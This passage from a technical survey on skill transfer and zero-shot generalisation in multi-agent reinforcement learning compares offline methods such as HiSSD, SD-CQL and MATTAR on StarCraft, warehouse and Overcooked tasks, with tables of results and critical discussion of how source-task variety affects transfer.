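where $h$ is an agent's history, $Z$ is the set of skills, $\pi(a \mid h, z)$ is the probability of action $a$ under skill $z$, and $\sigma_m$ is the rule for choosing skills in task $m$. Only $\sigma_m$ depends on the task. Suppose two cooks can fetch onions, fetch dishes and serve, and they move to a kitchen where soup cooks twice as fast. They should now fetch the dish earlier, so their best actions change at many moments, but they need no new skill.

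The assumption that tasks share a set of skills can be trivially true. If every skill is a single action, any two tasks with the same actions share a set of skills, and performance depends entirely on the rule for choosing among them.

It also leaves open where the target's rule for choosing skills comes from. A team with no data from the target has to use a rule learned from the source tasks. In Target 2 of the A/B game, agents who know both A and B have every skill they need, but they would still play AA because nothing in the source recordings shows that BB now earns a higher reward. Zero-shot transfer therefore works only if the same observations call for the same skills in the target as in the source.

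### The recordings and the maps

Fuxiang Zhang and colleagues published ODIS, the first of the methods discussed here, in 2023. Later work reuses its StarCraft recordings and its three sets of maps:

| Task set | Source maps | Unseen maps |
|---|---|---|
| Marine-Easy | 3m, 5m, 10m | The other equal marine battles from 4m to 12m |
| Marine-Hard | 3m, 5m_vs_6m, 9m_vs_10m | Four equal battles (4m, 5m, 10m, 12m) and five where the team is outnumbered, from 7m_vs_8m to 13m_vs_15m |
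| Stalker-Zealot | 2s3z, 2s4z, 3s5z | Ten other equal battles, with one to four stalkers and three to six zealots on each side |

The recordings have four quality levels. Expert recordings come from a QMIX team that trained for 2 million steps. Medium recordings come from a QMIX team that won roughly half as often, though the ratio varies by map. On 5m_vs_6m, the expert team won 72% of its recorded battles and the medium team 28%. Medium-expert recordings mix the two, and medium-replay recordings contain everything the medium team did while it was learning.

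### From ODIS to HiSSD

ODIS first learns a set of skills from the recordings of all source tasks together, using the global state. It then trains a policy that picks, for each agent, the skill with the highest estimated value.

Liu, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Generalizable Skills from Offline Multi-Task Data for Multi-Agent Cooperation*, argue that ODIS omits how a battle develops over time and what is specific to each task. Their method, HiSSD, gives each agent two skills at every step, each a list of numbers that a network computes from what the agent has observed.

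The common skill $c$ captures what the tasks share. HiSSD trains it by predicting the next global state from all agents' common skills, and it gives more weight to recorded steps that turned out better than expected:

$$\max\; \mathbb{E}\left[\exp\!\left(\frac{r + \gamma V_{t+1} - V_t}{\alpha}\right) \log f(s_{t+1} \mid c_t)\right],$$

where $V$ is an estimate of the team's remaining return and $f$ is the predictor. This weighting is mild. Liu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 10, and a perfect battle returns about 20, so a step that beats expectations by 2 counts only 22% more than an average one.

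HiSSD trains the task-specific skill to have similar values for agents in the same task and different values for agents in different tasks. It then trains a final network to copy the recorded action, given the agent's observation and both skills. During play, each agent computes both skills from its own observations, without a task label.

The next table gives win rates in percent on Marine-Hard for the three training maps and the nine unseen maps, averaged from the results for each map. Imitation is a transformer that copies recorded actions without using skills, and its averages use the better of two versions on each map.

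| Recordings | Imitation, seen / unseen | ODIS, seen / unseen | HiSSD, seen / unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 81 / 47 | 78 / 48 | 87 / 62 |
| Medium-expert | 42 / 39 | 38 / 44 | 71 / 56 |
| Medium-replay | 47 / 41 | 45 / 42 | 50 / 48 |
| Medium | 50 / 26 | 62 / 35 | 54 / 47 |

HiSSD did best on unseen maps at every level of recording quality. With expert recordings, the gap between its win rates on seen and unseen maps was 25 points, compared with 30 for ODIS and 34 for imitation. When Liu and colleagues removed the common skills and kept only the task-specific ones, HiSSD's win rate on unseen maps with expert recordings fell from 61% to 46%, about the same as imitation. Most of the transfer therefore depends on the common skills.

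The averages hide a large difference between maps. With expert recordings, HiSSD won 93% of battles on the four unseen maps where the armies are equal, but only 37% on the five where the team is outnumbered. Here are all the outnumbered maps, seen and unseen:

| Map | In training? | Imitation | ODIS | HiSSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5m_vs_6m | Yes | 50 | 54 | 66 |
| 7m_vs_8m | No | 19 | 25 | 35 |
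| 8m_vs_9m | No | 16 | 20 | 47 |
| 9m_vs_10m | Yes | 95 | 80 | 96 |
| 10m_vs_11m | No | 45 | 42 | 86 |
| 10m_vs_12m | No | 1 | 2 | 15 |
| 13m_vs_15m | No | 0 | 2 | 1 |

All three methods did worse on 7m_vs_8m and 8m_vs_9m than on the training maps with five and nine marines, even though one extra enemy matters less as the armies grow, so both maps should be easier than 5m_vs_6m. A likely reason, also seen in the ACE experiment, is that five marines should all shoot the same enemy but eight should split their fire. The recordings show five marines and nine marines firing in different patterns, and the networks seem to have learned both patterns but not how firing should change with the number of marines.

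HiSSD's 86% win rate on 10m_vs_11m is at least as good as the 77% reached by MAPPO teams that Akula and colleagues trained from scratch on that task. But on 8m_vs_9m, the MAPPO teams reached 94%, twice HiSSD's win rate.

HiSSD has less of an advantage when the armies mix unit types. On the unseen Stalker-Zealot maps, it won 69% of games with expert recordings, against 63% for ODIS and 61% for imitation. With medium recordings, it won only 17%, behind both ODIS (25%) and imitation (20%). Even with expert recordings, it did badly on some maps, such as 1s5z, which has fewer stalkers than any source map. It won 17% of games there, while imitation won 46%. Liu and colleagues suspect that patterns of cooperation are harder to learn from limited data when the units have different abilities.

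Plots of the learned skills suggest another reason that skills transfer between battle sizes. The task-specific skills for 3m, 4m and 5m start out clearly separate but grow more alike as a battle goes on. As marines die, a large battle turns into a small one, so a team trained on 3m has already learned something about the end of 12m.

### SD-CQL, step by step

Wang and colleagues designed SD-CQL to learn from fewer and smaller source tasks. Their method doesn't use the global state or the reward to find skills. Each agent's skill comes from predicting what that agent will observe next, which doesn't depend directly on the size of the team. SD-CQL trains as follows:

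1. **Encode the observation.** The network splits agent $i$'s observation into one block about the agent itself and one for each other unit. A transformer turns them into encodings $E_{i,0}, E_{i,1}, \dots$, so it accepts any number of units, like the population-invariant networks described earlier.
2. **Extract a skill.** A linear layer compresses $E_{i,0}$, the agent's encoding of itself, into a skill $z_i$ of 32 numbers.
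3. **Predict the next observation.** A decoder receives $z_i$ and partly masked encodings of the other units, and outputs a prediction $\hat{o}^i_{t+1}$. The loss is the average error over the $N$ agents:

$$\mathcal{L}_{Rec} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{MSE}(\hat{o}^i_{t+1}, o^i_{t+1}).$$

4. **Score the actions.** One network scores the six actions that involve no enemy, such as moving. Another scores an attack on each enemy separately. Both read $z_i$, but their errors don't change how the network forms skills.
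5. **Learn the team's value.** As in QMIX, a mixing network combines the agents' scores into $Q_{tot}$, and training reduces the gap between that estimate and the reward plus the best estimate for the next step:

$$\mathcal{L}_{TD} = \Big[Q_{tot}(\boldsymbol{\tau}, \mathbf{a} \mid \mathbf{z}) - \big(r + \gamma \max_{\mathbf{a}'} \bar{Q}_{tot}(\boldsymbol{\tau}', \mathbf{a}' \mid \mathbf{z}')\big)\Big]^2.$$

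Here $\boldsymbol{\tau}$ is the agents' joint history, a prime marks the next step, and $\bar{Q}_{tot}$ is a copy of the network that updates only every 80 training steps.

6. **Distrust unrecorded actions.** The next loss lowers the scores of randomly chosen actions and raises those of recorded ones:

$$\mathcal{L}_{CQL} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{a} \sim \mu}[Q(\boldsymbol{\tau}, \mathbf{a} \mid \mathbf{z})] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{a} \sim \mathcal{D}}[Q(\boldsymbol{\tau}, \mathbf{a} \mid \mathbf{z})],$$

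where $\mu$ picks actions uniformly and $\mathcal{D}$ is the recordings.

7. **Stay close to the recorded play.** An imitation loss turns each agent's scores into probabilities and compares them with $\beta_i$, the action the recorded agent took:

$$\mathcal{L}_{BC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{CE}(\mathrm{softmax}(Q_i), \beta_i),$$

where CE is the cross-entropy, which is small when the recorded action has a high probability.

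8. **Add everything up.** The total loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\eta)\,(\mathcal{L}_{TD} + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{CQL}) + \eta\,\mathcal{L}_{BC} + \mathcal{L}_{Rec}.$$

In each of 35,000 training steps, the algorithm samples recorded battles from every source task, computes this loss for each task, and updates the networks to reduce the sum. During play, each agent computes its skill from its own observations and takes its top-scoring action.

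Suppose a badly hurt marine always retreats in the recordings, and the network scores retreating at 6 and attacking at 9. With only these two actions, $\mathcal{L}_{CQL}$ is 7.5 − 6 = 1.5. Reducing it lowers the score for attacking and raises the score for retreating by equal amounts, until retreating scores higher or the other losses counteract this.

The weight $\eta$ sets how much the team imitates the recordings and how much it tries to improve on them. Wang and colleagues chose it separately for each task set and quality level. They usually used 0.5, but used 0.9 on Marine-Hard with medium and medium-replay recordings, so training there was mostly imitation.

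### One source map, larger and smaller targets

Wang and colleagues tested SD-CQL with very little variety in the training data by training teams on expert recordings of a single map. One group trained on 3m and played larger battles, while the other trained on 10m and played smaller ones. The table gives win rates in percent, averaged over five training runs.

| Trained on | Tested on | Imitation | ODIS | SD-CQL |
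|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | 3m | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| | 5m | 82 | 38 | 91 |
| | 8m | 39 | 12 | 45 |
| | 12m | 9 | 6 | 31 |
| 10m | 10m | 100 | 89 | 99 |
| | 8m | 99 | 91 | 100 |
| | 5m | 4 | 88 | 93 |
| | 3m | 0 | 13 | 41 |

Imitation's win rate fell from 99% with eight marines to 4% with five. Ten expert marines usually win before losing five, so the recordings probably contain few even fights of five against five. SD-CQL won 93% at that size but only 28% without its skill-prediction step, so learning to predict observations clearly helped in this direction.

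The evidence for transfer from small battles to large ones is much weaker. Over the five maps in that test, the full method averaged 61%, while a version with neither the skill-prediction step nor the imitation loss averaged 57%. The standard deviation between training runs was 13 to 16 points.

Wang and colleagues also looked at what the skills correspond to. On the 3m and 12m maps, the skill vectors fell into groups that matched two behaviours, retreating when health was low and attacking otherwise. In 12m, marines with the attack skill sometimes fired and sometimes advanced, which fits one skill covering several actions. However, they looked at only one battle from each map, and cut the 12m battle from over 150 steps to about 20.

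### How much do skills add to imitation?

With three source maps, SD-CQL beat the other methods on 8 of 12 combinations of task set and data quality. It lost the other four to plain imitation by one or two points each: Marine-Easy and Marine-Hard with expert recordings, Marine-Hard with medium-replay, and Stalker-Zealot with medium. Its largest win was on Stalker-Zealot with medium-expert recordings, where it averaged 66%, compared with 40% for the best imitation method.

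The next table separates seen from unseen maps for expert recordings, using the imitation version that did better on each task set overall.

| Task set | Imitation, seen / unseen | SD-CQL, seen / unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Marine-Easy | 100 / 99 | 100 / 96 |
| Marine-Hard | 86 / 58 | 76 / 59 |
| Stalker-Zealot | 90 / 62 | 84 / 73 |

On Stalker-Zealot, SD-CQL did worse than imitation on the maps it had trained on but better on new ones, as one would hope from general skills. On Marine-Hard, it scored ten points lower than imitation on the training maps and barely higher on new ones. Marine-Easy is too easy to show a difference between the methods.

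The two papers also report different results for the older methods. On the same 12 Marine-Hard maps with expert recordings, ODIS averages 55% in the paper on HiSSD and 21% in the paper on SD-CQL. Part of the difference may come from which policy each paper evaluated. Wang and colleagues report the policy at the end of training, while Liu and colleagues report the best policy from each training run. Finding the best policy requires test battles on the target maps, which aren't possible without access to the target.

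That can't be the whole explanation, since plain imitation scores 65% in the SD-CQL paper but 55% in the HiSSD paper. HiSSD averages 68% in its own paper, 13 points above the imitation baseline there but only 3 points above the one in the SD-CQL paper. It is therefore uncertain whether extracting skills works better than copying expert play with a good transformer on these maps. The evidence that it does is stronger when the recordings are of mixed quality or the team size changes a lot.

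### Skills for the whole team

HiSSD and SD-CQL let each agent choose its own skill, so agents can end up with skills that don't work together, as can happen when they follow different conventions. *Bi-Level Knowledge Transfer for Multi-Task Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with BiKT, which also transfers knowledge about combinations of skills.

BiKT first extracts individual skills from the recordings, then finds coordinated combinations of them, called tactics. It compresses each tactic into a short list of numbers and stores these in a codebook, a fixed list of possible tactics. A transformer infers skills and then tactics before choosing actions. Zhang and colleagues report strong results on unseen tasks in StarCraft and the Multi-Particle Environment.

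Transferring tactics assumes that tasks share good combinations of skills. This is stronger than assuming they share only the skills, but it comes closer to what a team needs. However, teammates can still choose different tactics if each agent infers the tactic only from its own observations.

### Following one skill to a new map

Win rates can show that something carried over between tasks, but they don't identify which skill it was. *Offline Multi-agent Continual Cooperation via Skill Partition and Reuse* traces a particular skill from one battle to another. Its method, COMAD, learns from recordings of tasks that arrive one after another. Because new tasks may need new skills, COMAD gives each unfamiliar task its own output layers, or head, and reuses an old head when the new task's states resemble those it has seen before.

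COMAD trains on each task in two stages. In the first, it learns skills from that task's recordings alone. In the second, it also uses skills from earlier tasks, weighted by how common the current state was in each task's recordings. If a state was three times as common in task 1 as in task 2, and other weights are equal, the skills from task 1 get three quarters of the weight.

In the marine sequence with expert recordings, 5m_vs_6m came just before 7m_vs_8m. During the first stage on 5m_vs_6m, the team learned focus fire, in which several marines shoot the same enemy, and its win rate reached about 0.6. The same head had a win rate of nearly 0.3 on 7m_vs_8m before any training on that map. The second stage raised this above 0.4. When the team trained on 7m_vs_8m, it learned better positioning, and its win rate on 5m_vs_6m also rose from 0.6 to roughly 0.8.

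The two maps plausibly share focus fire as a skill, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The researchers identified the skill from the agents' behaviour, and the head also contains everything else the team learned on 5m_vs_6m. The team had also trained on earlier marine maps. Focus fire also needs adjusting as a team grows, as the ACE experiment showed.

Each StarCraft test in this section also stays within one family of maps. Teams are tested with the same types of unit they trained with, either marines or stalkers and zealots, always against a scripted enemy and for the same kind of reward. Most of the unseen maps in Marine-Easy lie between the smallest and largest source maps. Success on such maps could come from skills that a team selects anew in each task, or from a policy that changes smoothly with the number of units. Testing marine skills on a map where the team has to block a narrow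 passage would help distinguish these explanations. *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies the coverage of the source tasks as a key factor in results on unseen tasks.

Liu and colleagues also tested HiSSD outside StarCraft, on the simulated robot HalfCheetah, with six agents each controlling one joint. Each task either left the robot intact or disabled one joint. HiSSD had the highest average return on both unseen tasks, but other methods did better on three of the five training tasks. These tasks are again similar to one another, since the robot and its goal stay the same.

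COMAD's tests cover more varied tasks, but the team trains on recordings of each task before the final evaluation, so the tests measure learning and remembering more than zero-shot transfer. In one game, agents collect food whose position differs between tasks. With expert recordings, COMAD averaged 99 out of 100 across the sequence of tasks. A network trained on all the tasks together averaged 79, and HiSSD, trained on one task after another, averaged 19. Walking to food is useful in every task, but the destination a team learns in one task is wrong for the next.

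## How many source tasks, and how varied

The offline teams in the StarCraft tests learned from one map or three, and nobody added maps one at a time to measure how much each helped. An extra map should help, because a firing rule learned only with five marines can fail with eight, as the ACE experiment showed, and one learned only with eight can fail with five. A team that has to win at both sizes needs a rule that adjusts to the number of marines, and that rule should also work with twelve.

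For source tasks $S_1, \dots, S_n$ and a target $T$, the team needs

$$\Pi^*_{S_1} \cap \dots \cap \Pi^*_{S_n} \subseteq \Pi^*_T,$$

where each $\Pi^*$ now contains rules that can run at any team size. Every rule that is optimal in all the sources must also be optimal in the target, which can be true even if no single source would be enough. Each added source can only shrink the set on the left. If it shrinks to nothing, because two sources demand different behaviour in situations the agents can't tell apart, the team has to compromise and gets worse at both.

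### A new task as a mixture of old ones

Qin, Chen and colleagues made an early attempt to use several sources deliberately. Their method, MATTAR, comes from *Multi-Agent Policy Transfer via Task Relationship Modeling* (2022). It describes each task by a vector of 32 numbers, the task's representation, and works as follows:

1. Give each of the three or four source tasks a random vector, all at right angles to one another, and never change them.
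2. Train a network that turns a task's vector into weights for a forward model. The forward model predicts the next state, the next observation and the reward from the current state, observation and action.
3. Train a team on all the source tasks with a version of QMIX that accepts any number of units. The networks also receive the task's vector as an input.
4. In a new task, freeze the policy and the network from step 2. Write the new task's vector as a mixture of the old ones, $z = \sum_i \mu_i z_i$, where the weights $\mu_i$ are at least 0 and sum to 1. Adjust these weights, along with the forward model's output layers, until the model predicts the new task well.
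5. Feed $z$ to the frozen policy and play.

Step 4 takes 50,000 steps in the target, so this isn't quite zero-shot transfer, although the policy itself gets no practice there.

The next table gives average win rates in percent on the unseen StarCraft maps. The comparison method, UPDeT, uses a transformer to transfer from one source map at a time. One UPDeT column gives the result from the best source for each target, and the other gives the average over all sources.

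| Unseen maps | MATTAR | MATTAR with $z = 0$ | UPDeT, best source | UPDeT, average source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marines (12 maps) | 79 | 72 | 74 | 52 |
| Stalkers and zealots (4 maps) | 47 | 5 | 32 | 18 |
| Marines, marauders and medivacs (5 maps) | 62 | 9 | 38 | 25 |

The two UPDeT columns show how much the choice of a single source matters. Finding the best one, however, required trying every source on the target. MATTAR did better on average without that search.

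Qin and colleagues conclude from the $z = 0$ column that task representations are indispensable. I don't think the ablation is strong enough evidence for that, because the zero vector never occurs in training.

With the task vector set to zero, the team also fails on maps it has trained on, and its win rate on 2s3z drops from 100% to 15%. The ablation therefore shows that the trained networks rely on the task vector. It does not show whether describing the task helps, because the paper reports no comparison between MATTAR and a team that never had a task vector.

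The mixing weights are more informative. For 4m, the largest weight (0.61) went to 5m, and for 3s5z_vs_3s7z it went to 3s5z_vs_3s6z (also 0.61). Oddly, for 10m_vs_12m, 5m and 10m_vs_11m each got 0.43. Qin and colleagues suggest that a large battle breaks up into groups of about five, so skills from 5m apply within each group. That may be right, but the resulting team won only about 8% of its battles before fine-tuning. After 2 million steps of fine-tuning, it won about 86%, compared with 40% for a team trained from scratch.

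MATTAR measures how similar two tasks are by their dynamics and rewards, so it can rate two tasks as similar even when they require different strategies. A mixture of source tasks also can't describe a task outside their range. Qin and colleagues acknowledge this second limitation and say they did not test transfer to very dissimilar tasks.

*Learning Task Embeddings for Teamwork Adaptation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues, 2022) describes a way for agents to work out their task as they act. An encoder summarises the agents' observations, actions and rewards so far in a form that helps predict the next observations and rewards. In the paper's example, two warehouse robots should go to the same side if all the shelves are there, but split up if there are shelves at both ends. The summaries improved fine-tuning in several cases, but not all.

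### One task hurts, six help

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2023), a different group from the one that designed SD-CQL, asked more directly whether extra source tasks help in *Multi-Task Multi-Agent Shared Layers are Universal Cognition of Multi-Agent Coordination*. They split each agent's network into front layers, which process observations and are separate for each task, and back layers, which score actions and are shared by all tasks. The network takes an observation and an action together and outputs one score for the pair, so the shared layers fit tasks with any number of actions. For a new task, the researchers froze the shared layers and trained new front layers.

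They transferred shared layers from one, three and six StarCraft maps:

- **One map.** Layers from 8m_vs_9m or 27m_vs_30m made the team end lower on 5m_vs_6m than a team trained from scratch. This is clear negative transfer, and between marine maps at that.
- **Three maps.** The layers sped up learning on MMM2 and 3s_vs_5z, and improved the final result on 3s_vs_5z and 6h_vs_8z. They made no difference on bane_vs_bane.
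- **Six maps.** The layers now sped up learning on bane_vs_bane too, and worked better on 6h_vs_8z than the layers from three maps.

Wang and colleagues attribute the harm from a single source map to overfitting, and conclude that the shared layers become more general with more tasks. The results fit that explanation, but the targets changed along with the number of sources. No target appears in both the one-map and three-map tests, so the comparison across numbers of sources depends on two maps.

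The kinds of map changed along with the number. On bane_vs_bane, both armies consist of small, fast zerglings and exploding banelings. None of the three maps that didn't help contains zerglings, but the set of six includes two maps where the enemy is a swarm of them. One well-chosen map might have helped as much as the extra three.

The frozen layers also did better than layers that kept training, at least on 3s5z_vs_3s6z. Wang and colleagues explain that the new front layers produce large errors at first, which disrupt the old knowledge. The cooks and the robot arm lost their skills during fine-tuning in much the same way.

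### Four environments, up to ten source tasks

The largest experiment on the number of source tasks is in *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, which Hidaoui, Ebead and colleagues at InstaDeep published in September 2026. They trained models on recordings of 28 tasks and tested them, without further training, on 34 others.

| Environment | What the team does | Training tasks | Test tasks |
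|---|---|---|---|
| Level-based foraging (LBF) | Collect food, some of which takes several agents to lift | 5, with 2 to 5 agents | 4, with 3 to 8 agents |
| RWARE | Deliver shelves in a warehouse | 8, with 2 to 8 robots | 12, with 16 or 32 robots |
| Connector | Draw paths to targets without blocking teammates | 10, with 3 to 13 agents | 11, with 18 to 45 agents |
| SMAX, a simplified SMAC | Fight battles between marines | 5, with 3 to 10 marines | 7, with 4 to 13 marines |

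The recordings come from teams at various stages of learning, so they mix poor and expert play. All the models use the same kind of network, in which agents choose one after another:

$$\pi(\mathbf{a} \mid \boldsymbol{\tau}) = \prod_{k=1}^{n} \pi^{i_k}\big(a^{i_k} \mid \boldsymbol{\tau}, a^{i_1}, \dots, a^{i_{k-1}}\big).$$

Here $\boldsymbol{\tau}$ is the history of the whole team and $i_1, \dots, i_n$ is the order in which the agents choose. Each agent knows what every teammate has observed and what earlier agents have just chosen, as in ACE. The results therefore cover centralised teams, and transfer may be harder for agents that see only their own observations.

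The three models learn from the recordings in different ways. One only imitates them. Another uses conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers the scores of unrecorded actions, as in SD-CQL. The third uses an adapted version of the algorithm in *Oryx* (Formanek, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2025), which was designed for coordinating many agents offline. No model receives a label for the task.

To train on many tasks at once, Hidaoui and colleagues pad the inputs for missing agents, shuffle the order of the agents, and draw an equal share of every batch from each task. With eight warehouses and a batch of 480 samples, each warehouse supplies 60. The equal shares mattered most, because when they filled each batch from one randomly chosen task instead, returns on the unseen warehouses fell by 37% for the two Q-learning models.

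Updates for different tasks can undo one another. *A Multitask-Based Transfer Framework for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents a stricter remedy, which adjusts each update so that it never points against the update direction for any single task.

### What the gains are worth

Hidaoui and colleagues raised the number of training tasks from one to the maximum in each environment and kept the test tasks the same. Returns on the test tasks rose with the number of training tasks in nearly every case. Averaged over the three algorithms, the gain over training on a single task was 5.4-fold on RWARE, 1.3-fold on LBF, 2.9-fold on Connector and 3.2-fold on SMAX.

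These gains are ratios, which look large when the starting return is close to zero, so the next table adds the returns with all the training tasks. A return of 1 is what a team reached by practising on the test task itself. The last column is a rough estimate, calculated by dividing the average of the three returns by the reported gain.

| Environment | Oryx | CQL | Imitation | Gain | Return after one task (estimate) |
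|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RWARE | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.42 | 5.4 | 0.10 |
| LBF | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 1.3 | 0.55 |
| Connector | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 2.9 | 0.26 |
| SMAX | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 3.2 | 0.26 |

RWARE had the largest relative improvement but the lowest final returns. SMAX had the largest absolute improvement, nearly 0.6, followed by Connector at 0.5. The foraging teams gained least because a single source already gave them more than half of the achievable return. The RWARE result is still impressive. In warehouses with 16 and 32 robots, a model trained only on recordings of up to eight robots earned a little over half the return of a team trained there.

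The starting point also depends on which single task a model trains on. In the MATTAR comparison, UPDeT won 74% of the unseen marine battles with the best source task and 52% with an average one. Choosing a single task that resembled the targets would have made the ratios smaller.

On SMAX, a return of 0.89 doesn't mean that the team won 89% of its battles, because a losing team can earn reward for the damage it does, and the practised team may itself do badly on the hardest maps. HiSSD, for example, won only 1% of its battles on 13m_vs_15m, one of the SMAX test tasks.

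More source tasks did not always help. On LBF, the CQL model's returns fell as the number of tasks grew. Hidaoui and colleagues suspect that the recordings are the cause, since they contain mostly expert play and CQL does better with a mixture. On RWARE, adding tasks steadily lowered performance on the training tasks but raised it on the test tasks.

### More recordings, larger models and the plateau

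A model trained on eight tasks also has more recordings than a model trained on one. To separate the effect of more recordings from that of more tasks, Hidaoui and colleagues kept the warehouse tasks the same and increased the recordings fivefold, from about 48 million steps to 246 million across all eight tasks. Performance improved on the training tasks but levelled off on the test tasks. Training only on the best recordings, from the final third of each team's learning, raised returns on the training tasks but hardly changed them on the test tasks.

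This is good evidence that quantity alone doesn't explain the gains, at least in RWARE, the only environment where they varied it. But the additional recordings came from the same learners and probably repeat the same habits. A cleaner test, which they didn't run, would divide a fixed number of steps among one, two, four and eight tasks.

Larger models did help on RWARE, where returns on both training and test tasks rose as the network grew from 116,000 to 6.2 million parameters. When Formanek and colleagues trained on one task at a time, the smallest of these sizes had worked best. A larger network seems to learn things from a varied set of tasks that it doesn't learn from a single task.

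Returns on the test tasks eventually stopped rising as the number of training tasks grew. Hidaoui and colleagues attribute this plateau to model size. That may be right for RWARE, but in the other environments performance stopped improving at much smaller network sizes, and the main experiments already used 6.2 million parameters in every environment. It's more likely that the last few tasks added little that the earlier ones hadn't covered.

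McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, tested much larger numbers of source tasks. Their agents learned by playing 1 to 10,000 automatically generated levels of four games, including Overcooked. In all four games, the performance gap between familiar and new levels was close to zero at about 1,000 levels.

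The diminishing returns are clearest in Capture the Flag, where two teams of two try to steal each other's flag. The table gives Elo ratings, the measure of skill used in chess.

| Training levels | Rating on a training level | Rating on new levels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 604 | 258 |
| 10 | 882 | 773 |
| 100 | 1245 | 1248 |
| 1,000 | 1142 | 1349 |
| 10,000 | 1124 | 1369 |

On new levels, a team trained on ten levels should beat a team trained on one about 95% of the time, but a team trained on 10,000 should beat a team trained on 1,000 only 53% of the time. The team trained on 100 levels did best on the familiar level, so here too, training more broadly eventually hurt performance on a familiar task. These level counts don't translate directly into numbers of tasks, because the levels of a game differ only in layout, while the InstaDeep tasks also differ in team size.

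### Task coverage

Hidaoui and colleagues also offer a theory of why varied tasks help. For each state $s$ and action $a$, they compare two tasks $z$ and $z'$ by the difference in reward, $\delta_R(s,a)$, and the total variation distance between the dynamics, $\delta_P(s,a)$. The distance between the tasks is the largest weighted sum of the two:

$$d(z,z') = \max_{s,a}\big[\delta_R(s,a) + c\,\delta_P(s,a)\big].$$

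The weight $c = \gamma R_{max}/(1-\gamma)$ reflects how much future reward can depend on the next state. The theory then makes three assumptions:

- All tasks have the same states, actions and starting distribution once the inputs have been padded.
- For some constant $L$, the return of any policy changes by at most $L\,d(z,z')$ from one task to another.
- The trained policy falls at most $\varepsilon_{train}$ short of the best return in every training task.

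Under these assumptions, the trained policy $\pi_\theta$ loses little on a test task that is close to some training task $z_i$:

$$J_{test}(\pi^*_{test}) - J_{test}(\pi_\theta) \le \varepsilon_{train} + 2L \min_i d(z_i, z_{test}),$$

where $J$ is the expected return. The proof goes through the nearest training task, at distance $r$. The test task's best policy would lose at most $Lr$ if it moved there. In that task, the trained policy is within $\varepsilon_{train}$ of anything the best policy can earn. Moving the trained policy back to the test task costs at most another $Lr$.

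Adding training tasks can reduce the minimum distance, and a larger model can reduce $\varepsilon_{train}$. Mahajan and colleagues earlier proved a similar result for teams with different capabilities. An ideal policy that treats every new team like the most similar training team loses at most a constant times the distance between the two teams.

Good coverage implies approximate containment, meaning that if a training task is close enough to the target, every policy that is nearly optimal in the training task is also nearly optimal in the target. Coverage is sufficient for transfer but not necessary, because two tasks can share all their optimal behaviour without being close. In Target 1 of the A/B game, for example, the copied policy was optimal although every reward had changed.

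The bound also depends only on the nearest training task, so it doesn't account for how source tasks can work together. By this bound, training on both the five-marine and eight-marine battles helps a team no more than training on whichever is closer to the target. But a team needs both to rule out the firing rules that work at only one size.

The bound is almost uninformative for the actual tasks. A wall in only one of two warehouses is enough to raise $\delta_P$ to its maximum of 1, as with the blocked corner tile in a kitchen. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a largest reward of 1, the distance between the two warehouses is then at least 99 out of a possible 100. Nearly all pairs of different warehouses are this far apart, so adding another warehouse to the training set barely changes the minimum distance. Hidaoui and colleagues themselves warn that the assumption about $L$ may fail when task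 structure changes abruptly.

They can't compute the distance directly, so they describe each task by two numbers, such as the numbers of allies and enemies in SMAX, rescale them to run from 0 to 1, and measure the distance between tasks on those numbers. A test task's proxy coverage is 1 minus its distance from the nearest training task. If the only training task is 3m, the coverage of 8m_vs_9m is 0.29. With all five training tasks, it rises to 0.87 because the nearest is now 7m_vs_8m. The coverage of 13m_vs_15m reaches only 0.49 with the same five tasks.

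Proxy coverage can't fall as training tasks are added, because a new task can only bring the nearest one closer. The rise that Hidaoui and colleagues report in every environment is therefore weak evidence for the theory, although the theory predicts it. Better evidence would be coverage predicting where returns improve most, but it doesn't. Coverage rose most steeply on SMAX and LBF, yet LBF had the smallest gain in returns. On Connector, coverage levelled off early, although returns nearly tripled.

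Connector also shows that such a description can miss how similar the tasks look to each agent. All its test grids are larger than any in training, but agents start on about 1% of the cells in both. Each agent sees only the area around it and the positions of the targets. As a result, much of what it faces looks the same on a grid 72 cells wide as on one 39 cells wide. The same was true of Choe's 20,000 robots, which may explain why transfer to much larger teams worked well in both cases.

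All 34 test tasks come from the same four environments as the training tasks, and each model was trained and tested within one environment. Hidaoui and colleagues leave transfer between environments to future work. Cherepanov, Bulichev and colleagues trained a single model, MARL-GPT, on recordings from StarCraft, Google Research Football and the path-finding environment POGEMA, and report that it performs well across all three. One network can evidently store skills for three very different games, but this result doesn't show whether training on football improves a team's play in StarCraft.

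## Training one pair across many layouts to work with new partners

Most of the agents described so far faced a new task with the teammates they had trained with, but a household robot would face an unfamiliar kitchen and an unfamiliar person at the same time. Zero-shot coordination means working well with a new partner without any joint practice. Researchers usually test it through cross-play, and most experiments use the five standard kitchens of the onion-soup version of Overcooked.

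### Private conventions and unfamiliar situations

The simplest way to train two cooks is self-play, in which one policy controls both. Counter Circuit, one of the five kitchens, has a long counter in the middle and a corridor around it that is too narrow for the cooks to pass each other. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) describes two agents trained by self-play in this kitchen. One learned to walk clockwise, with the upper cook doing more of the work, and the other learned to walk anticlockwise, with the lower cook doing more. Each does well with a copy of itself, but they struggle with each other.

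Self-play does not correct this. In a competitive game, a player with one fixed habit starts losing to its copy and has to try something else. Two cooks who both walk clockwise have no such pressure, because they would make fewer soups if only one of them switched direction. They keep practising one arrangement, just as a team that has settled on AA has no reason to try an equally good BB.

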